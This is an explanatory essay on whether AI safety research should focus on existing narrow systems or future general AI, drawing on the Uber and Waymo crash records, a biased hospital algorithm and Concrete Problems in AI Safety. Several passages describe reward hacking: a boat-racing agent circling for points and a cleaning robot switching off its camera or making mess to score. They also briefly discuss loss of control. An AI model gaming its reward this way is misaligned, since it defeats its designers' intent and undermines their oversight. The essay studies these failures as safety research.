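# Whether AI safety research should focus on near-term narrow systems or on long-term general intelligence

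## What is meant by narrow and general AI, and by near-term and long-term safety research

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether a system malfunctions or works well towards a goal its makers did not want. Researchers have long disagreed about which systems to study. Some work on failures they can observe in existing AI, and others on failures they expect from AI more capable than any yet built. In 2016, two well-known organisations represented these positions. OpenAI, a research laboratory announced in December 2015, favoured experiments on the machine learning of the time, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, favoured mathematical theory about future systems.

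The debate is usually framed as narrow versus general AI, and as near-term versus long-term research. Writers often treat these two distinctions as interchangeable. This caused little confusion in 2016, but it causes more now that companies sell general-purpose systems. Some of the disagreement about priorities comes from people using the same word to mean different things.

### How developers train an AI system

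Most software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, a developer instead writes a program with many adjustable numbers, feeds it examples, and has an algorithm change the numbers until the outputs come out right. Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most leading systems, arranges simple calculating units in layers. The adjustable numbers, known as weights, are the strengths of the connections between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and whose deeper layers combine those into faces. The weights settle into these patterns because the patterns reduce mistakes, not because anyone programmed them in, and the developers may be unable to explain how the finished model works.

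Let w stand for all the weights, x for an example, y for the right answer to it, and f(x; w) for the model's output. A loss function L measures how far f(x; w) is from y, and training searches for the w that minimizes the average loss over the training examples. Because that average covers only the training examples, a low average loss guarantees very little when a driving system trained only on dry roads encounters snow. Such a difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distributional shift.

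Chatbots and similar systems are trained in two main stages. In pre-training, the developer exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use, partly through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The system tries something, a rule called the reward function turns its behaviour into a numerical score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function can be an automatic check of the answer to a mathematics problem, but for conversation it is usually based on people's preferences between answers, which works only as long as those people can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system well when checking its work is too expensive or too difficult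 to do often.

Training optimises a system for whatever the reward function scores, so the designers' goal shapes the result only as far as the reward function captures it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an example that researchers still cite. A system was trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the system found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

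The boat-racing system had worked as programmed. Earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score is called reward hacking. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has given a general reason to expect it, which MIRI quoted in its list of frequently asked questions in 2016. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining n − k to extreme values, because the objective does not constrain them. In the boat race, one of the variables left out of the objective was whether the boat finished.

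### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks. A driving system, for example, turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering and braking, but it cannot summarise a contract, however well it drives. MIRI's example was a powerful chess computer that cannot play any other game.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, across subjects. Human intelligence is the model for "general". MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* notes that people can do theoretical physics, software engineering and heart surgery with one fairly small set of adaptations, and did not need to evolve a separate mental module for each. A superintelligence would be much more capable than the best people in virtually every field, not just in a single field such as mathematics.

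The leading models of 2026 are not narrow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* writes software, analyses financial data, develops new methods for difficult physics computations, designs hardware components and can control robots. It can work for days on a loosely defined engineering problem while directing hundreds of copies of itself or other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* fills in tax forms, looks for flats and tests websites. It also scores 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

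Whether such a model is already an AGI depends on how one reads "most". Fable 5.2 scores 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made from freelance projects, up from 17.9 per cent for the previous version. That is still short of "most", though it is only one measure of one kind of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a looser term, general-purpose AI, for anything that can perform a wide variety of tasks, including models that predict the structures of many kinds of biological molecule. It also calls the abilities of general-purpose systems "jagged", because a model may answer graduate-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture.

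The border between narrow and general AI is blurred. In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, Nate Soares (2016), who ran MIRI at the time, compared it to the edge of space, which is also fuzzy but still matters to engineers because aircraft and spacecraft face different constraints. The distinction has since become more complicated, because a company can take a general-purpose model, train it further on X-ray images or put it behind a customer-service chat, and sell the result for a single purpose. The product looks narrow to the buyer, but the general model underneath may bring its own ways of failing.

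### OpenAI, MIRI and the AI of 2016

None of this existed when the two organisations set out their positions. Deep learning had made machines good at recognising objects in images, transcribing speech and translating between languages. In ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition contest, the lowest error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people. But engineers built each system for a specific task, and attempts to generalise these narrow solutions had made little progress. Even good systems made strange errors, such as labelling a picture that looked like random noise to people as a specific object, with high confidence.

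OpenAI (2015), which announced the laboratory as a non-profit, described the AI of its day as having "impressive but narrow capabilities". The founders expected researchers to keep reducing AI's limits until, in the extreme case, machines matched people on virtually every intellectual task. They wanted there to be a leading laboratory by then that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. The original announcement also mentioned safety. As reprinted in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, it said the founders wanted AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely"; the copy now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". OpenAI later described its work on its website as "discovering and enacting the path to safe artificial general intelligence".

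MIRI is much older. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its first aim was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, by MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky had realised that matching such an AI to human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute moved most of its research there. It took its present name in 2013. For the next five years it concentrated on foundational mathematics, including agent foundations, the study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. (It has since given up hope that this work would pay off in time, and now campaigns for a halt to AI development.)

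OpenAI had far more money than MIRI. Soares (2015) announced that MIRI's summer appeal had raised $631,957 from 263 donors, the most of any of its fundraisers. A single appeal is not comparable with a long-term pledge of $1 billion, but grants from one funder also show a large gap. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. The two organizations' long-term views were more alike than their methods suggest. Both thought human-level AI would matter most in the end and could do great damage, and both declined to put a firm date on it.

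### Four meanings of "near-term" and "long-term"

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that people in AI ethics and policy used "near-term" and "long-term" inconsistently, and that even individual authors switched between meanings. Miles Brundage, for instance, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. Other writers associated the long term with uncertainty or with the survival of humanity.

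Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone separated four dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether the work concerns current AI or much more advanced AI.
- Impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether it concerns problems that are fairly well understood or speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether it concerns harms of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

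Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a scale with many positions between the ends. The first two describe what a person studies, while the last two have more to do with why. The four are not fully independent, since anyone who wants to work on the largest harms will probably have to accept speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension causes much of the disagreement between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones.

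Prunkl and Whittlestone's best evidence that the confusion causes problems is an exchange from 2016. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* that superhuman AI threatens humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superhuman AI was coming soon. Etzioni had used a survey about timing to answer a claim about capability and extreme impacts. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem in advance.

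Three cases show how far the dimensions can come apart.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Existing, narrow | Start now, last for generations | High for the bias, low for its later effects | Small for each decision, large across a labour market |
| A self-driving crash | Existing, narrow | Immediate | High | Usually a few people |
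| An AGI within two years | Beyond any existing system | Start soon, may be permanent | Low | Possibly everyone |

Only the crash fits the usual label. Investigators can recover the sensor records, find the fault and correct it, and the case is at the near end of all four dimensions. The size of the harm still has to be judged carefully, because a software fault can be present in every one of the hundred thousand cars that run the software.

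A hiring tool is no more advanced than a driving system, and probably less. Suppose a firm trains one on past decisions in which managers passed over applicants from one group. The tool reproduces the pattern, the rejected applicants earn less, their children start with less, and the next tool is trained on records that the first one helped to create. An auditor can measure the tool's bias now but can only guess at its effect on later generations, which may be the larger part of the harm. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite lasting inequality from current algorithms as the kind of question researchers overlook when they assume that long-term effects must come from advanced machines.

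AGI fits this scheme imperfectly. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capabilities as a kind of time horizon, with today's systems at one end and the far future at the other. That was a fair shorthand in 2020, when nearly everyone who discussed AGI placed it well in the future. But if AGI is two years away, it is both highly capable and near in time, and a scale from "current" to "much more advanced" capabilities cannot show how soon it will arrive. The scheme needs a separate dimension for the date of arrival.

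### Breadth, date and existence

"Narrow" and "general" describe how many kinds of task a system can do, while "near-term" and "long-term" describe when a problem will arrive. Both narrow and general systems can pose problems in either period. For example, cities may still need safer driving software in 2060, whether the first AGI arrives long before then or long after.

A further distinction, whether the system exists yet, matters more to researchers in practice. Research on present systems is safety work on failures that can be observed and tested in AI that exists now. Research on future systems is safety work on failures expected only, or mainly, in AI more capable than any that exists at the time of the research. In 2016 the available systems were narrow, so research on present systems meant research on narrow AI, and anyone interested in general AI had to rely on theory or on experiments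 with much weaker stand-ins. Ten years later, researchers can rent a general-purpose model and look for its failures directly, so research on present systems is no longer limited to narrow AI. How much researchers can learn from this work about stronger models depends on carry-over, the degree to which a safety finding or method from weaker systems still holds for stronger ones.

These distinctions matter more for choosing research if AGI is expected soon. If AGI is fifty years away, prioritising the most urgent problems and prioritising existing systems lead to much the same projects, and theorists have decades to develop their ideas. If it is two years away, prioritising urgent problems means working on AGI, while prioritising existing systems may not. A theory that needs ten years to mature would then come too late. An experiment on a current model might be finished in time, but its results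 might not carry over to AGI. The forecast therefore affects which research is feasible as well as which is urgent, and "near-term research" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it means work on urgent problems or work on existing systems.

The distinction between safety engineering and alignment also matters. Safety engineering is the part of building a system that keeps its failures within acceptable limits. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goal its designers intend. A car that brakes late because dirt has covered a camera needs better safety engineering. The boat that circled its lagoon was in good working order but had an alignment problem. Soares thought that engineers could not separate safety engineering from the ordinary work of making AI capable, which gives companies some reason to do it anyway, but that too little work was being done on alignment.

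In 2016 MIRI said that "only a handful of people" were working on the open problems in its technical agenda. The field has grown since, but a researcher who spends three years studying the failures of driving software cannot use that time to study general-purpose models or the theory of machines that do not exist. The question is which systems safety research should study, given limited people and money.

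## Whether firms building narrow AI neglect safety because getting it to work is hard

Most companies working on AI in 2016 resembled neither OpenAI nor MIRI. They were building narrow products such as speech recognisers, driving systems and software for hospitals. One complaint about these companies, which the Concerning AI podcast aired in September 2016, was that they gave safety very little thought because they had their hands full. The argument goes like this:

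- Making a narrow system work takes nearly all of a firm's effort.
- Safety is a separate task from making the system work.
- Therefore safety gets little or no thought.

If firms building narrow AI neglect safety because getting it to work is hard, they leave many problems where an outside safety researcher could do a lot of good. Outside researchers have more reason to work on problems those firms don't address if the firms already make narrow systems safe for their own reasons.

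The claim that narrow AI takes a lot of effort to get working is plausible, though hard to measure. Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who had just moved from Google to OpenAI, gave an example in a conversation with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Conn (2016) published in *Transcript*. A speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers with no background noise could be almost as good as a person, but it did terribly on accented or noisy speech. A firm that wants to sell such a product still has a great deal of work to do after the first good demonstration.

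### Safety as part of getting a system to work

The argument is weakest where it treats safety as a separate task, because much of the work of getting a narrow system to function is also safety work. A car that fails to detect pedestrians is both bad at driving and dangerous, and engineers who improve its detection fix both faults. Baum relayed Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers talk about building bridges, not about building bridges that don't fall down.

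Soares thought safety engineering was inseparable from building the system, and gave aerospace as an example. Some aerospace engineers spend their time on failsafes or backup life support, but they are ordinary members of the project, and nobody relies on a committee of ethicists to supervise them. He thought AI engineers were coming to accept this view.

Russell was criticizing AI researchers as well as describing an ideal. In Baum's account, he said they were less likely than civil engineers to take for granted that the social effects of their work matter. So even if safety is part of good engineering, it remains unclear how many AI firms were doing good engineering.

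Firms can also easily put off some safety engineering. Soares's examples included making a system fail gracefully and building early warnings that help operators catch a failure. These add nothing to a demonstration that goes well, so a firm short of time can leave them out and still have an impressive product, at least until something goes wrong.

### Where performance and safety come apart

Ordinary performance measures can also miss harm because they count every mistake equally. Amodei mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. In an accuracy figure, that error counts the same as confusing two breeds of dog.

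Suppose a system makes several kinds of mistake, where mistake i happens with frequency pᵢ and does harm hᵢ. The error rate is the sum of the pᵢ, while the expected harm is the sum of pᵢ × hᵢ. Reducing errors usually reduces harm too. But if engineers remove a common, mild mistake by accepting a few more of a rare, terrible one, the error rate falls while the expected harm can rise.

A worse problem arises when the firm measures the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimated that such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year. The system gave each patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile were automatically put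 forward for this care, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration.

The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, using records from 2013 to 2015. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The cause was the developers' choice of target. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the system predicted future health-care costs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients.

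The researchers tested for bias by asking whether patients with the same score had the same average outcome in both groups. If R is the score and Y is the outcome, the test is whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where E means the average. With cost as Y, the system passed. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes it as well calibrated, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. With illness as Y, it failed. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those automatically put forward, and the researchers calculated that without the bias they would have made up 46.5 per cent.

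The product worked by the measure its developers had chosen, so the difficulty of getting it to work does not explain the bias. More effort on predicting costs would have left the bias in place. Cost stood in for health here, as points stood in for finishing in the boat race, so this is an alignment problem in a narrow system. The bias was also quite easy to reduce once somebody had found it. According to HealthExec, retraining the system on a combination of health and cost cut the bias by 84 per cent.

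Finding it was the harder part, because algorithms like this are usually proprietary and patients who never hear about a programme can't know that a score kept them out of it. Obermeyer and colleagues had rare access to the inputs, the predictions and what later happened to the patients.

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

A driving system's worst failures are much easier to see. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

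| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Began tracking her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed again that she was stationary, then that she was moving along the next lane |
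| 1.5 | Unknown object | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Placed her fully in the car's path and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. These were failures of both performance and safety.

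The car's behavior in the last 1.2 seconds followed from Uber's design. Uber had built in a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for a hazard that wasn't there. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator during it. If the system still couldn't avoid a collision after the pause, Uber had designed it to slow the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber thus accepted more risk of a fatal mistake in exchange for fewer common, mild ones, which is the trade described above.

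A car travelling at speed v and braking steadily at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. The Volvo was travelling at 43 mph (about 19.3 metres per second) and had roughly 22 metres left. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of about 27 metres. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which gives about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so even full braking might not have stopped the car in time, but the impact would have been much slower than the actual 39 mph.

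The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo's automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

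The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

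The Uber division responsible had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also listed where Herzberg crossed, her impairment by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quoted the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that Uber "did not make safety the top priority".

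This case fits the 2016 argument better than the other evidence here, because Uber gave up three layers of protection to make development easier. It added the pause to keep false alarms from disrupting the drive, turned off the Volvo's automatic braking because it interfered with Uber's equipment, and removed the second operator so that it could test more.

Even so, Uber had given safety some thought. Its operators had at least three weeks of training, which included a closed course where motorised dummies simulated jaywalkers. It banned phones at the wheel, and in the eleven months before the crash it caught 18 operators breaking the rule and dismissed nine of them. But Uber did not design its software to expect jaywalkers, a damning omission given that it trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

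The repairs did not take long, either. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and started again nine months later. By then it had set up a safety department, put two people back in each car, removed the pause and changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's automatic braking could stay switched on. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This was Uber's own simulation, however, and the company resumed testing only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. But Uber could clearly have changed a radar frequency and hired a safety manager before Herzberg died, so the difficulty of building a self-driving car doesn't explain why it had done neither.

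### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo has worked on the same difficult problem and now runs a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
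|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row is equivalent to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, the most relevant comparison with Tempe, and would expect 93 with human drivers.

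The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas on streets other than freeways, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. The group includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the figures don't show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. They may also slightly understate the human crash rate, since many human crashes go unreported. Waymo corrects for this in the figure for all injuries but not in the other two.

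Part of Waymo's advantage could come from having newer cars. To test this, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims.

Analysts have raised another limit, which is that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths, counted separately from serious injuries. And the figures are Waymo's own, although they rest on crash reports that US regulators require, and Waymo publishes the data for others to check.

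Allowing for all this, a reduction of 82 to 95 per cent is too large for the choice of comparison group to explain. A firm could not have achieved that while ignoring accidents. Waymo says it tests every new version of its software against set criteria before release and prepares a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

The contrast with Uber has a lot to do with what each firm needed its system to do. Waymo sells rides without a driver, so its product doesn't work unless the software avoids crashes. Uber's test cars had a person at the wheel who was supposed to make up for the software's mistakes, so Uber could put a system on the road that was nowhere near safe by itself. The comparison is imperfect because it sets a prototype from 2018 against a mature service from 2026, and because firms that handle safety badly may not last long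 enough to publish eight years of progress. But it does show that a firm can work on a hard engineering problem without neglecting safety.

### What researchers on narrow AI worried about in 2016

Neither company's example shows what people in the field were thinking when the argument was made. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference* is a useful record of that. It was written by an attendee of a conference on AI safety that the White House and Carnegie Mellon University held on 27 and 28 June 2016. The attendee was mainly interested in whether people could control very advanced AI. Between 70 and 100 people were in the room at any one time, mostly from American universities, government and industry.

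Most of the talks were about making existing kinds of systems reliable, especially in cars and health care. Speakers wanted proper hazard analysis and better ways to prove that a system was safe. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that the field had not focused enough on safety and that this had to change. His statement concedes part of the complaint about neglect, but it also shows that one of the field's most senior figures wanted more safety work.

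Fear of public reaction was one motive for caring about safety. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, speaking of the next 12 to 24 months, argued that AI could soon save many lives but that a single accident might frighten people into freezing research. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI with genetically modified crops, which had failed to spread in Europe after a public backlash. The attendee thought people at the conference also cared strongly about safety for its own sake.

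The crash in Tempe came less than 21 months later, within Moore's window. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, but Waymo's mileage shows there was no general freeze. Still, a firm that expected one death to stop its whole programme had a strong commercial reason to prevent one. That reason is much weaker when the harm is hard to see, as with the hospital algorithm, which passed over sick people for years without any event that a newspaper could report.

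But the audience was amused when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft brought up superintelligence. Ed Felten, the White House official who had the idea for the conference, thought a "robot apocalypse" was unlikely, and most of the audience seemed to agree. The attendee was surprised that almost nobody took long-term safety seriously, and thought none of them knew the actual arguments. Conn, who watched all four White House meetings on AI that summer, noticed the same attitude. Researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described their own work in terms of control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced AI.

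This evidence is biased because people who go to a conference on AI safety care more about safety than people who don't. The notes also rest partly on conversations with about a dozen people. Baum remembered a different atmosphere from his own days as an engineer. When he raised the social effects of their research, his colleagues would listen and then tell him, more or less, "Okay, that's nice. Now get back to work." They thought those effects were somebody else's job.

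### Whether safety can be somebody else's job

Amodei had heard AI researchers say much the same and did not greatly mind. He told Baum that research depends on specialisation, and that someone who only wants to build a better speech system can reasonably leave the social effects to others, as long as enough people in the field work on them. He worried that too few people had been working on them, at least until about a year before, though he thought the number was rising. He also said he had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on these problems.

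This answer works well for a research field but less well for a company. If a speech researcher ignores safety, a colleague at another university can study how speech systems fail and publish the results. But only someone inside Uber could have turned the Volvo's brakes back on or checked whether the operators were watching the road, and among more than 1,000 people it was nobody's full-time job. To prevent accidents, every firm needs enough people working on safety, however many there are in the field as a whole.

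### Accidents and loss of control

The charge that narrow-AI firms gave "no thought" to safety can mean that they ignored accidents or that they ignored the possibility of AI systems escaping human control. People who worry mainly about the second can hear engineers discuss reliable braking and conclude that none of them are thinking about safety.

Firms building narrow AI do not generally neglect accidents. Researchers were worried about them in 2016, and Waymo has since cut them dramatically. But Uber gave accidents much too little thought in 2018, and Dietterich believed something similar of the field. A firm can also miss a serious harm because it never measures it, as happened with the hospital algorithm.

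In 2016, firms building narrow AI did largely neglect the risk of losing control of AI, but the 2016 argument gives the wrong reason. The people at the conference left out superintelligence because they thought it was remote or silly. They were not too busy for safety, since they spent two days discussing it.

It is also doubtful that a firm whose product can only drive has a duty to do this kind of thinking. Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur and podcast host, is worried about very general systems but wants self-driving cars sooner. In *Nathan Labenz on recent AI breakthroughs and navigating the growing rift*, he argues that such a car can do only one thing and is "not going to start doing science one day by surprise". He considers a system that can do science and pursue long-range goals completely different.

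Labenz is right about self-driving cars. A driving system can kill people, but it can't act beyond the road. Its maker has to make sure that a person can stop it and that attackers can't take it over, which is ordinary safety engineering. Reading about superintelligence in 2017 would not have helped an Uber engineer prevent the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by one of the company's self-driving test cars in 2018.

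One could object that driving firms help develop techniques that later go into more general systems. That gives them some responsibility for what they publish and share, but the whole field has the same responsibility. Amodei's division of labour works well here, because a specialist elsewhere can study loss of control without access to a car company's braking systems.

The exemption applies only while the product is narrow. A car company that builds its software on a general-purpose model, or uses one to write and test the driving code, has to consider what that model might do besides its assigned task.

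## OpenAI's approach in 2016: studying failures in systems that already exist

The best-known case for studying existing systems is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five research problems that they thought people could start testing at once. OpenAI did not lead the paper. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and the others worked at OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. But Dario Amodei moved to OpenAI that summer and kept working on the problems there, and Paul Christiano of Berkeley had joined him by 2017, so half the authors were soon at OpenAI.

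OpenAI announced the paper in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which mentioned that many machine-learning researchers wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. The paper's five problems were an answer to that question.

### The five problems

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, in which a system built for a task does something harmful that its designer didn't expect. They sorted accidents by where the designer's plan fails. The designer may choose the wrong objective, may choose the right one but be unable to check often enough whether the system is meeting it, or may have the right objective but a system that does harm because it is still learning or has learned from poor data. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

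A wrong objective can cause negative side effects. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase on the way, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but can't list everything that might break. A more general remedy is to penalise change itself, by deducting points in proportion to the distance d(sₜ, s₀) between the room's current state sₜ and its initial state s₀. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this robot would also resist changes it didn't cause, such as those made by people. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going.

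A wrong objective can also lead to reward hacking. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans could make more of them. If the designer notices that a clean office usually goes with heavy use of bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot could pour it down the drain. Amodei and colleagues thought such cases had general causes beyond careless design. For instance, a robot's sensors show it only part of the office, so any reward based on what it senses could be hacked. The researchers also expected more complicated systems to have more ways to hack their rewards.

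The problem of scalable oversight arises when the robot has to decide what to throw away, such as sweet wrappers, and what to keep, such as mobile phones. It could ask people about every object it finds, but nobody would want a robot that asked so often, so it has to learn from a few answers what people would say about the rest. Amodei and colleagues suggested a simple first experiment, in which a system sees its reward in only 10 per cent of its attempts and researchers measure whether it learns nearly as fast as it does when it always sees the reward.

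The last two problems arise from learning. In safe exploration, the robot has to try new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when the designers know all the dangers in advance, but they are unlikely to know them all for a system that runs a power grid.

Distributional shift occurs when a system is used in conditions that differ from its training, as when a cleaning robot trained on a factory floor uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. If a situation x has frequency p₀(x) in training and p\*(x) in use, one existing remedy is to weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x). A situation that makes up 1 per cent of training but 20 per cent of use then counts twenty times as much. This assumes that the right response to x is the same in training and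 in use. Amodei and colleagues objected that nobody can test that assumption, so a system relying on it could fail without warning. They preferred a system that detects when it is likely to perform badly, and proposed starting with a speech recogniser that reliably estimates its own accuracy on noisy or accented speech.

### Why they left out superintelligence

Public discussion of AI accidents had mostly been about extreme cases, such as a superintelligence with a badly chosen objective. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without these cases, and that raising them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

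*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted that its five problems would become more important as reinforcement learning spread, as systems worked in more complicated surroundings and as people gave them more control. It did not argue that superintelligence was impossible or harmless. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called all five long-term research questions, which were minor at the time but would matter for future systems. "Near-term" is therefore a poor label for this work, because although its experiments used present systems, much of its purpose concerned future ones.

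Amodei and colleagues also briefly compared their work with MIRI's in the paper. They noted that MIRI had studied some of the same problems at a more philosophical level and had not focused much on applying its work to modern machine learning. They thought their own practical experiments would be useful against many possible risks, both short-term and long-term.

The paper won praise from people who disagreed about superintelligence. Oren Etzioni, who had disputed Bostrom's warnings, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Holden Karnofsky (2016) welcomed it on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about advanced AI. He disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, so his praise was not independent, and Etzioni's is more telling. Amodei thought that doubts like Etzioni's had come largely from vagueness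 about how anyone could work on long-term risk, and the paper offered problems that a researcher could write about.

### The feedback-loop argument

Amodei gave his reasons for starting with existing systems in the August 2016 conversation with Seth Baum that Conn published. They amount to this argument:

- Researchers make progress by guessing how a system might fail, testing the guess and then revising it.
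- They can run such tests only on systems that exist.
- The extreme scenarios are the same problems, such as side effects and reward hacking, in systems more powerful than people.
- So researchers should begin with the failures they can test now, and can expect the results to help with the extreme scenarios later.

Amodei called this cycle of guessing and testing the empirical feedback loop, and thought science in general had benefited a lot from it. A test can show that a system has one part of a predicted problem but not another, which is hard to work out by thinking alone.

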